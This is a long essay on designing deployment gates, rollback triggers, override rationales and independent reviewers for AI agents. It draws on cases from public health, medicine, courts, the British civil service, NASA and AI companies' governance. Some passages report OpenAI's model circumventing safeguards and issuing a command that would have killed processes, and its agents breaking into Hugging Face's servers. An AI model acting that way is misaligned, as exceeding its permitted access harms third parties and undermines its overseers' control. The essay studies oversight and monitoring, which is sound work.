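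On March 22, with infections growing exponentially, Merkel announced that the brake now had to be used wherever the figure was above 100, according to the Bundesregierung's *Meeting between Federal Chancellor Merkel and the Heads of Government* (2021). Many districts and states had passed that level. Nine days later, the premiers of Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg were still urging their colleagues to apply it without further thought or hesitation, in a letter headed *Corona* (Söder and Kretschmann, 2021). They didn't name the states they meant.

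The brake was weak because the agreement didn't itself close anything. Each of Germany's 16 states had to change its own regulations, so in practice the trigger gave each government another chance to decide whether to act. VG Hagenbach, a local authority, reported from a federal announcement that the states had until then mostly decided on such measures under their own responsibility.

In April, parliament made the brake federal law. The federal health ministry's draft made it binding nationwide and applied it district by district. Once a district crossed the threshold, the brake took effect without needing the state government's agreement.

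The premiers who hesitated may have had reasons. An outbreak in one factory can push a small district above 100 without much spread outside it, and closing shops there might do more harm than good. An automatic rule would close them anyway. But infections that double every two weeks quadruple in the month it takes to argue about them. A refund agent under attack presents a similar problem, but the firm has an advantage over the premiers because it can build the trigger into its payment system. When the auditor enters the sixth error, the system withdraws the agent's credentials without waiting for anyone to decide.

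### When the agent may resume

After a rollback, the people who want the agent back will soon ask what it must demonstrate before it is redeployed. If the firm hasn't decided this beforehand, it will negotiate the conditions while refunds pile up.

Staff catch the agent's errors until it resumes, so auditors would count the errors in its drafts. Letting it resume after a single week with a count below 6 is far too weak a rule. An agent whose average has risen to 8 has a 19% chance of such a week in any given week, and a 57% chance of at least one in four weeks.

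A trigger that fires through bad luck would also mislead the team about its repairs. The following week's count will most likely fall back towards 2 whatever the team does, so a team that has changed the agent's instructions will believe the change worked.

This is why the agent has to pass the whole gate again. In the larger audit, with 7,752 drafts, an agent that makes 8 errors per 10,000 drafts passes 13% of the time. The checks cost about $19,000, which is a lot to pay after a false alarm and another reason to begin with a partial rollback. For example, the firm could restore a $50 limit once the auditor has traced each error to its cause, and require the full audit only for the return to $200.

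Someone other than the head of customer service should decide whether to restart after a rollback, given what the experiments found about early optimism. The 1997 study tested having a new person decide only whether to stop, but people may read the evidence just as hopefully when deciding whether to restart.

OpenAI's handling of the long-running model shows how much is left undecided when nobody sets the conditions in advance. The company built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to keep its instructions in mind during long tasks, and added the monitor that follows whole sessions. When it recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several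 weeks.

This is sensible engineering, but the replay mostly tests whether old failures would get through again, and the original problem was failures that nobody had foreseen. OpenAI doesn't say how many missed actions, or how severe, would have kept the model offline. It rated one missed action as low severity even though the command would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on the machine it was using. The command had no effect only because it timed out. The rating may be right, since the damage would have stayed on one machine. Defining "low severity" before the replay would have settled this without anyone having to trust the people who wanted the model back.

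For its research systems, OpenAI later used conditions that engineers can check more easily, such as whether a program can reach the internet. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then examined each type of work separately before letting it restart. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation from the internet and other systems, and much of the work with Astra stays paused until it meets the new standard. The company wrote these requirements in the weeks after the stop, so they weren't agreed in advance either.

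Germany's "federal emergency brake" law set the conditions for lifting COVID-19 restrictions as well as imposing them. Restrictions began in a district after three days in a row above 100 new cases per 100,000 people per week, and ended only after five working days in a row below that threshold. The stricter condition for reopening kept districts near the threshold from opening and closing every few days, and shopkeepers could look up in the law what reopening required.

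## Written reasons for overriding a warning indicator

If the refund agent fails its floor or sets off its rollback trigger, the outcome is already fixed, but a warning indicator leaves the decision open. Suppose the agent has passed its audit and the head of customer service is ready to approve it on December 1, but new accounts made 14% of November's refund claims, above the 10% that triggers the firm's fraud warning. The November sale may explain the rise. The head of customer service can still approve the agent, but has to write down the reasons for overriding the warning.

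Managers may override an indicator but not a floor, because an indicator is only a rough sign. If the firm would never excuse missing a limit, that limit should be a floor.

### Why going ahead needs reasons and refusing doesn't

The head of customer service can also refuse an expansion that meets every floor and triggers no warning indicator. Like overriding a warning, this goes against the measures, but it needs no written rationale.

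Requiring written reasons for a choice makes it less attractive, because writing takes effort. Managers usually want to go ahead, so the firm requires written reasons for overriding a warning. Good reasons for refusing can also be hard to put into words. OpenAI's testers could only say that the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, and Roger Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger to Challenger. Requiring written evidence for a refusal shifts the burden of proof onto the people who are worried.

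The objection to requiring written reasons only for overrides is that it biases the record. If the firm overrides 20 warnings and four of the expansions go badly, it has a file on each of the four. If it refuses 20 expansions that would have been safe, it has no files on them. Anyone who reviews the record will conclude that the firm's only fault is taking too many risks, and the firm will grow more cautious every year. Some managers may also refuse expansions just to avoid the paperwork.

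This is a serious problem where delay leads to deaths, as with the cancer-screening tool, so a hospital should probably require reasons for both decisions. The refund firm needs only a log of refusals with the date, the indicator readings and a one-line reason such as "fraud team uneasy". Nobody has to approve the reason, so a hunch is enough.

### What the writing is supposed to do

Having to write down a reason might improve a decision by making the writer think. Someone who types "the rise is due to the sale" may realise that they never checked whether these customers bought anything in the sale. Writers might also take more care because other people will read the reason and they don't want to look careless. Even if the decision doesn't improve, the firm can later use the record to compare what happened with what the writer expected.

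Writing down the reasons for an override can make the writer think, expose their reasoning to others, or leave a record to score later. A firm would design the form differently depending on which of these it relied on. A private note is enough to make someone think, as long as they write it before they decide. Exposure requires a reader whose opinion the writer cares about. A record is useful for scoring only if it contains a prediction, however well the writer argues.

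### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

The best test of written reasons comes from medicine. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for flu, bronchitis and similar infections that antibiotics don't help. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the protocol for a large American trial, argues that many of these doctors may already know the guidelines, in which case more teaching will achieve little.

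Meeker and colleagues published the trial's results in JAMA in 2016. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that the trial covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and lasted 18 months. The researchers randomly assigned practices to one or more of three measures, or to none. One measure, "accountable justification", prompted doctors who ordered an antibiotic for such an infection to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If they typed nothing, the record noted that there was no justification. Doctors could avoid either entry by cancelling the order.

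Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the control group, which had received the same education about the guidelines. With justifications, it fell 7 percentage points more than in the control group (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), according to the review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*.

CIDRAP reports that in the 12 months after the requirement ended, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group. The gap shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. Doctors who had received monthly emails comparing them with the best performers kept a significant advantage.

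The requirement worked while it was in force but had little lasting effect on the doctors. This fits exposure better than the idea that writing changes how people think, though writing may make people think only when they have to write. Some doctors may also have found it easier to cancel the order than to write a reason. In any case, a firm that wants the effect has to keep the requirement.

An earlier pilot, reported in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no significant effect from justifications or the other measures, although prescribing for these infections fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% in a year. The pilot was too small to rule much out, since its estimate was compatible with the odds of a prescription either halving or doubling. But it shows why before-and-after comparisons can mislead. A firm that saw overrides fall by four-fifths after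 introducing written rationales would naturally credit the rationales, even if overrides would have fallen without them.

The larger trial also measured a simpler outcome than a gate needs. An antibiotic for one of these infections is nearly always a mistake, so fewer prescriptions meant better decisions. Many overrides of a fraud indicator are correct, so fewer overrides would not necessarily mean better decisions. The trial shows that having to give reasons can make people override less, but not that it makes them better at telling a good override from a bad one.

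### Reasons that nobody reads

Drug alerts show how the same requirement can fail. Hospital software warns doctors about possible problems, such as harmful drug interactions, and often asks for a reason if they override the warning. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Grizzle and colleagues (2007) analysed overrides at US veterans' medical centres and found that a common entry was that the prescriber had given no reason, even though the system required one for the most serious alerts. Other entries, such as a note that the patient was already taking both drugs, gave the pharmacist little information.

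Many alerts concern risks doctors already know about and have under control, so overriding one isn't necessarily reckless. But doctors see far too many alerts. A doctor who gets 50 a day and spends two minutes writing each reason would lose an hour and forty minutes, so they type whatever closes the window.

The refund firm might override only a few warnings a year, so it can spend an afternoon on each. It should keep its indicators few, ask for reasons in free text instead of offering a menu, and name someone who has to reply to each rationale. That person can check whether the rationale would fit any other warning, as "We are comfortable with the trend" would.

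### Do overrides improve decisions?

A manager who overrides a warning may know something that the indicator leaves out, or may just want to go ahead. Economists have studied similar overrides in hiring and in courts, where people make enough decisions to compare.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers saw the test's recommendation but could hire someone else. Managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires overall, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) summarise the result in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. If managers had mostly overridden the test because they had spotted something it had missed, those who did so most often should have hired the better workers.

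Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges could reject the recommendation and often did.

A fair comparison has to allow for leniency, since a judge who releases more people will see more of them reoffend. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the most lenient judges had released many of the kinds of people whom others detained. The researchers could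 estimate the missing outcomes from those releases.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the rest, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence on release.

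A rationale should name a fact that the indicator doesn't use and explain why that fact predicts safety. The 90% figure may not carry over to deployment gates, because the bail algorithm was built on years of local data, whereas the refund firm's 10% limit is a rough guess that a sensible person should find easier to improve on. Angelova and colleagues also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

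These courts also offer some evidence on exposure to blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then went back to normal, while misconduct hardly changed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a mistake does less harm to a judge who can point to a recommendation afterwards.

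If that is right, exposure makes people choose what they can defend, which isn't always best. At the refund firm, it would discourage bad overrides and some good ones. Losing those good overrides is acceptable where an unsafe approval does much more harm than a delay. Exposure would also make managers bolder when no indicator shows a warning, because they could blame the indicators if something went wrong.

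### Ministers who overrule their officials

The British government has used written overrides for decades. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers to Parliament for its spending. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* tells accounting officers to check major proposals against four standards: regularity (legal authority and budget), propriety, value for money, and feasibility.

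If a proposal fails a standard, the official first looks for a way to change it. If the minister wants to go ahead regardless, the official must name the standard and ask for a written instruction, called a *ministerial direction*. The official then promptly follows the direction and sends the papers to Parliament's spending watchdogs. The department publishes both the request and the direction unless the public interest requires secrecy. The direction makes the minister, rather than the official, accountable for the decision, as the Institute for Government (2021), a think tank, explains.

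The Treasury's rules also contain something like a floor, since a ministerial direction can't make an unlawful act lawful. Value for money works more like a warning indicator, because ministers may have good reasons to accept a poor score. The Institute for Government's *One direction* concludes that most directions are entirely legitimate.

The burden of proof also falls on those who want to proceed, as it would at a gate. In 2022 the Home Office planned to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda to deter others from crossing the Channel. According to *Ministerial Directions – Examples*, a collection of past cases, the department's top official objected that nobody could get enough evidence of a deterrent effect to show value for money. The official didn't argue that the plan would fail. The Home Secretary, Priti Patel, issued a direction and went ahead.

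| Period | Directions |
|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 26 in total, between 0 and 5 a year |
| 2011–2014 | None |
| 2018 | 7 |
| 2019 | 5 |
| 2020 | 19 |

The figures for the 1990s come from a Treasury answer in Hansard (2000), and those for 2011–2014 from the government's list, *Ministerial Directions*. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021) gives the last three. Recent counts may be too low, because the Treasury doesn't publish information on confidential directions, as it told a member of Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Powers*, 2026).

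Most of the directions in 2020 paid for schemes to keep businesses alive during the pandemic, when officials had no time to demonstrate value for money. The jump that year therefore doesn't show that ministers had become careless. The usual standard didn't suit an emergency, and the procedure let ministers set it aside openly.

The four years without a direction are harder to interpret. Ministers may have dropped doubtful plans, and the Institute for Government believes that they usually look for another option once officials warn them. But officials may also have stopped objecting. The Institute pointed out that during this period the government's own project reviewers gave 31 of 191 major projects one of their two worst ratings, and no accounting officer had formally objected to any of them. This doesn't prove that anyone kept quiet, because an official may honestly expect to rescue a troubled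 project. The presumption that directions will be published also dates from 2011, and publicity may have made both ministers and officials keener to avoid them.

Outcomes are hard to judge too. In 2015 ministers directed a grant to the charity Kids Company against official advice, and the charity collapsed soon afterwards. The Institute for Government calls it unusual for events to vindicate an objection so quickly. The first direction on feasibility, which concerned new technical qualifications that ministers wanted to introduce in 2020, is more typical. The qualifications started that year, but with only 1,029 students, and several later ones were delayed. The minister could say that the launch was on time, and the official could say that the system wasn't ready. They could have settled this by agreeing beforehand how many students would count as success.

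In the British system, the official writes the objection and the minister answers it, so the person who wants to go ahead doesn't get to describe the warning. The refund firm should likewise have its fraud team write the first paragraph of any rationale for overriding a warning about new accounts.

### A rationale for the refund agent

A reason for overriding a warning should be strong enough to bring the chance of danger down to an acceptable level. Of the 10,000 proposed expansions in the earlier example, 8,850 met the floor, and 300 of those were unsafe. Suppose an indicator warns about 70% of these unsafe expansions and 10% of the safe ones. It then gives 1,065 warnings, of which 210, or about 20%, concern unsafe expansions. If an unsafe approval does 20 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked expansion, the firm should go ahead only when the chance of danger is below 4.8%. To lower the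 chance from 20% to that level, the head of customer service needs evidence that is about five times as likely to turn up when an expansion is safe as when it is unsafe.

A check of 200 randomly chosen claims from new accounts can meet this standard. If a fraud ring had pushed new accounts' share of claims from 10% to 14%, at least 4 in every 14 claims from new accounts would be the ring's. Even if the fraud team recognised only a tenth of those, it would have a 0.3% chance of finding none among the 200. The check is much weaker against a small ring. If 1% of claims from new accounts were fraudulent and the team recognised every one, it would still have a 13% chance of finding none. The rationale therefore has to include a way to detect later any fraud the check missed.

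| Part | What the file contains on December 1 |
|---|---|
| Indicator overridden | New accounts made 14% of November's claims, against a limit of 10%. The firm has not overridden this indicator before. |
| New evidence | The fraud team checked 200 of these claims, chosen at random, and found no fraud. In 170 cases the customer had bought something in the November sale. |
| Forecast | "I am 80% confident that new accounts will make less than 10% of claims in January, and 90% confident that auditors will find at most two serious errors in refunds paid to new accounts by January 31." |
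| Expiry date | January 31. After that, staff approve all refunds to new accounts unless the firm makes a new decision. |
| What would prove it wrong | Three or more serious errors, or a share that stays above 10% in January |

The auditors can check all of the roughly 1,000 refunds that the agent pays to new accounts in two months. At three minutes each, the checks cost about $2,500. The forecast of at most two errors has a 92% chance of coming true if the true error rate for new accounts is 1 in 1,000, but only a 12% chance if the rate is 5 in 1,000, so it is a reasonable test.

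The January forecast tests the explanation as well as the outcome. The firm counts an account as new for 30 days, so nobody who joined during the November sale will still count as new in January. If new accounts still make 13% of claims then, the sale wasn't the whole reason, even if no money has gone missing. The firm should record that its reason was wrong and the good result was luck. Christmas shoppers could also keep the share up, which is why the forecast's stated probability is only 80%.

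The expiry date keeps 14% from becoming the accepted level without anyone deciding that it should. The Treasury tells its accounting officers that when circumstances change significantly, they should ask whether a direction still has support. A fixed date is safer because it doesn't depend on someone noticing the change.

### How many overrides are too many?

None of this research establishes what override rate should worry a firm. In one of the two main studies, managers who more often overrode the hiring test made worse hires, but in the other, good and bad judges overrode the bail algorithm about equally often. A firm with a high override rate should therefore read the overrides before it blames anyone.

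The override rate also depends on the indicator. In the example above, about 80% of the warnings concern safe expansions, so even a perfect judge would override about 80% of them. A rate of 95% is clearly too high, because the firm would then refuse only 53 of the 1,065 flagged expansions. Even if all 53 were unsafe, it would still approve at least 157 unsafe ones.

When a firm creates an indicator, it should therefore write down what share of warnings it expects to be false alarms, and hold a review when the share overridden is well above that. If it has no data, it could start by expecting half. Eight or more overrides in ten warnings would then happen by chance only about 5% of the time, so eight is a reasonable point for a review. The review may find that managers are ignoring the indicator or that its limit is too tight. The refund firm may wait years for ten warnings, so it should also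 hold a review after any failed forecast, and whenever somebody gives the same temporary explanation twice.

The outcomes of a manager's overrides are better evidence of their judgment than how often they override. If a manager overrides warnings without thinking, so that 20% of the expansions they approve are unsafe, there is a 79% chance that three or more of 20 overrides will turn out badly. For a careful manager who approves only at the 4.8% limit, the chance is about 7%. Three bad outcomes in 20 overrides are therefore a fairly good sign that someone else should make these decisions, provided that unsafe expansions become apparent in time.

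A firm that never overrides a warning should hold a review too. If managers obeyed all 1,065 warnings, they would block 855 safe expansions, and the indicator would have become a floor without anyone deciding it should. They couldn't learn this from their record, because nobody sees how a refused expansion would have gone. The firm can find out by trying a few refused expansions on a small scale. For instance, it could pick one in five at random, leave out any where a mistake would be hard to undo, and let the agent pay 100 refunds of up to $20 each. Each trial would cost at most $2,000, even if every payment were wrong, and the firm would learn something about how often its warnings are false.

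## Independent sign-off

After the head of customer service approves the refund agent, the internal auditor must also agree before the agent can pay anyone. This protects customers only if the auditor can find problems and is free to act on them.

Almost any company will call its reviewers independent, so it is better to ask questions that an outsider can check:

- Who appoints the reviewer, who pays them, and who can dismiss them?
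- What may the reviewer see, and whom may they talk to?
- Does a refusal block the expansion, delay it, or only count as advice?

At the refund firm, the board appoints and pays the auditor, who can open any payment record and talk to any employee. The expansion can't go ahead if the auditor refuses to sign off. A flaw in any one of these arrangements can undermine the others. For example, an auditor who sees only a summary has no grounds for refusing, and managers can ignore an auditor who sees everything but can only give advice.

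The choice of reviewer matters even when every candidate is honest. Suppose five auditors each independently have an 80% chance of rejecting an unsafe expansion. If the head of customer service could ask them one after another until somebody signed, the chance of approval would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The firm therefore has one auditor, whose refusal stands until the agent or the evidence changes.

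A veto can also make a firm too cautious, because people will blame the auditor for a theft but probably not for slow refunds. The firm can require the auditor to name the missing evidence in each refusal, and let the board's risk committee overturn the refusal in writing. The head of customer service doesn't control the committee either, so the consent would still be independent.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

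The best evidence on who should choose and pay a reviewer comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their two-year trial covered 473 plants, and 233 of them, chosen at random, came under new rules. These plants were randomly assigned auditors instead of picking their own, and a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee high enough to cover real measurements. Engineers later repeated the readings at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

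Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so it is hard to blame the old results on a few dishonest people or on poor training.

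The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest ones. The effect is modest, but the trial changed only the auditing, not the pollution limits. The regulator tended to punish extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report.

The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. Repeating measurements would also be hard for many AI risks. It is harder to remeasure the chance that a model will help someone attack a power grid than to put a probe in the same chimney a week later.

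The refund firm can copy them, because its auditors check drafts against bank records. If the auditors hid ten serious errors among the 7,752 drafts of the larger audit, an outside accountant who rechecked a random fifth of the drafts would have an 89% chance of finding at least one. The recheck would cost about $3,900 in staff time at the firm's usual rates.

### NASA after Columbia

An honest reviewer also needs the power to refuse sign-off. The space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people aboard. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch and made a hole in its heat protection. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

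The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget and waivers of technical requirements. The safety staff who were supposed to check the programme depended on it for funding.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies, so a manager under pressure couldn't reclassify falling foam as routine. It would verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

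NASA has a similar, though not identical, arrangement. After some reorganisation, it gave engineers, safety officials and medical officers their own lines of authority, which run up to the agency's head separately from the project managers. Under its rules, a manager who wants to accept a safety risk needs the relevant authority's agreement, and if the risk is to people's lives, those people or their representatives must also consent. An AI developer can't get this consent from the public, since most of the people at risk from a dangerous model won't know that a launch decision is being made.

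The arrangement faced a hard test in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching Discovery because foam could still break off one part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but didn't fight the decision, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and came back safely.

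A refusal at NASA could block a project manager but not the administrator. This is weaker than a veto, but it was an improvement on the night before the Challenger launch, when the engineers' objections never reached the top officials. Griffin knew what the objection was, who had made it and why, and he took responsibility for going ahead. The safe landing doesn't show that he was right, just as 24 earlier shuttle flights hadn't shown that Challenger was safe.

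### Who can refuse at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews each covered model. It judges how dangerous the model's capabilities are and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's chief executive or a designee.

The group passes only one of the tests of independence above, access to information. Leadership appoints its members and its chair for one-year terms. Leadership can also reject its recommendations or decide without it, so a refusal from the group is only advisory. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster".

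This design is defensible because the chief executive is accountable for the company, and an advisory group with a veto could delay an urgent fix by failing to meet. But a veto alone wouldn't make the group independent, because a chief executive who disliked its refusals could appoint different members the following year. OpenAI would also have to change who appoints them.

The board has more power, because its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. But a launch doesn't need the board's consent, so if the directors are busy or hear about a problem late, the model still launches. The default is the opposite at the refund firm, where the agent can only draft until the auditor signs.

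OpenAI had not changed this division of powers by September 2026. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California and EU law, refers readers to the same appendix for how the company governs deployments and says that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still applied the existing one.

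Management also controls the staff who produce the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a better claim to independence. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose some of the company's directors. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, from April 2026, let the Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, list of changes). Version 3.4, which took effect in July, keeps both powers.

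The Trust usually doesn't have to approve a launch, though. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Trust.

The exception is for decisions to proceed that rely on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. If this argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. This is independent sign-off, and it covers the argument most open to abuse, since every company in a race can point to the others. But under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret it, including what counts as a "major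 role", and is one of the two people whose power the exception limits. Anthropic could fix this by letting the Trust decide when its approval is needed.

The policy's other trigger works better. It requires an outside review when a report covers "highly capable" models and omits so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the risk from the public version. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare that too much is missing, so no one can block the review by disagreeing. The "highly capable" condition is the weak point, because a model meets it only if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar. Below that threshold, an outside review happens only if the Trust asks for one or Anthropic chooses to have one.

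Anthropic also has rules for picking reviewers. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal ties to Anthropic's staff. Reviewers also shouldn't depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success, but a firm that got 90% of its income from AI developers could still meet that condition. The Gujarat auditors had many clients too, and depending on each of them for the next contract was enough to corrupt their reports.

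The board and the Trust receive the risk report after the chief executive has approved it, and the reviewers get it within a week of that. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days, so their criticism may arrive more than a month after the decision. It could still influence the next decision, and reviewers are free to publish whatever isn't confidential. Anthropic says it will try to move their review ahead of the board's and the Trust's.

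| Reviewer | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer may see | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund firm's auditor | The board | All payment records and staff | Blocks the expansion |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Advises |
| Anthropic's Trust | Trustees choose their successors | Risk reports, internal feedback and regular briefings | Blocks if marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise advises |
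| Anthropic's outside reviewers | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Risk reports with only legally required redactions | Advises, usually in public |

### Outside assessors and the staff they talk to

A reviewer who sees only the finished model can miss problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on things that no test of the model can show, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs.

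In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Two months later the company announced a first phase with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ between assessors, and some have published theirs in detail.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI tests its models for behaviour such as deception. Transluce receives no compensation beyond computing, equipment and desk space. Its staff can read models' raw reasoning and look at selected internal tests. But OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

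Transluce has some protection against this. It will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get the complete findings. The second protection matters more for a deployment gate because the board can reverse a launch. Transluce can't, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction only because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

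Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

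Some limits on assessors are reasonable, because unrestricted access to the chat would expose trade secrets and personal matters, and a leaked security flaw could do real damage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is normal in computer security. But a worried employee is often the only person who knows where to look. If employees have to go through the company first, the assessor will mostly hear from people who are comfortable with the company listening.

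"Assessor" can also mean different jobs. Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be valuable, but it is closer to engineering help than to sign-off.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Six weeks before it announced the assessors, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on the company's own investigation, and Wang was a programme manager.

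OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the specific violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a public statement, it said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

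The researchers give a different account. Korbak says that OpenAI explained the firing orally, citing the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang says that the stated reason was access to an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had granted this access for recruiting, and Wang had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the researchers denied leaking to the press and warned that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending METR's work or giving auditors less access.

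Outsiders can't settle this, because the evidence about what the three shared isn't public. A company needs to be able to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person works on safety. OpenAI also didn't end its work with METR, one of the four assessors, which will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The fear of narrower access looks better founded, though the limits may have had other causes.

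The dismissals can weaken outside review even if OpenAI's account is entirely right. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't know how to avoid doing the same, so their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. If each employee is a little more cautious, it can become much less likely that anyone mentions a flaw, as with reviewers who won't contradict a confident boss.

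A company can reduce this problem without giving its staff immunity. It can write down what employees who deal with the evaluator may share, so that it is clear in advance what counts as a breach. It can also require the board's safety committee to review the evidence before management dismisses one of these employees. The committee could keep the details confidential and still tell staff whether the dismissal was related to legitimate communication with the evaluator.

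### Nurses who check each other's work

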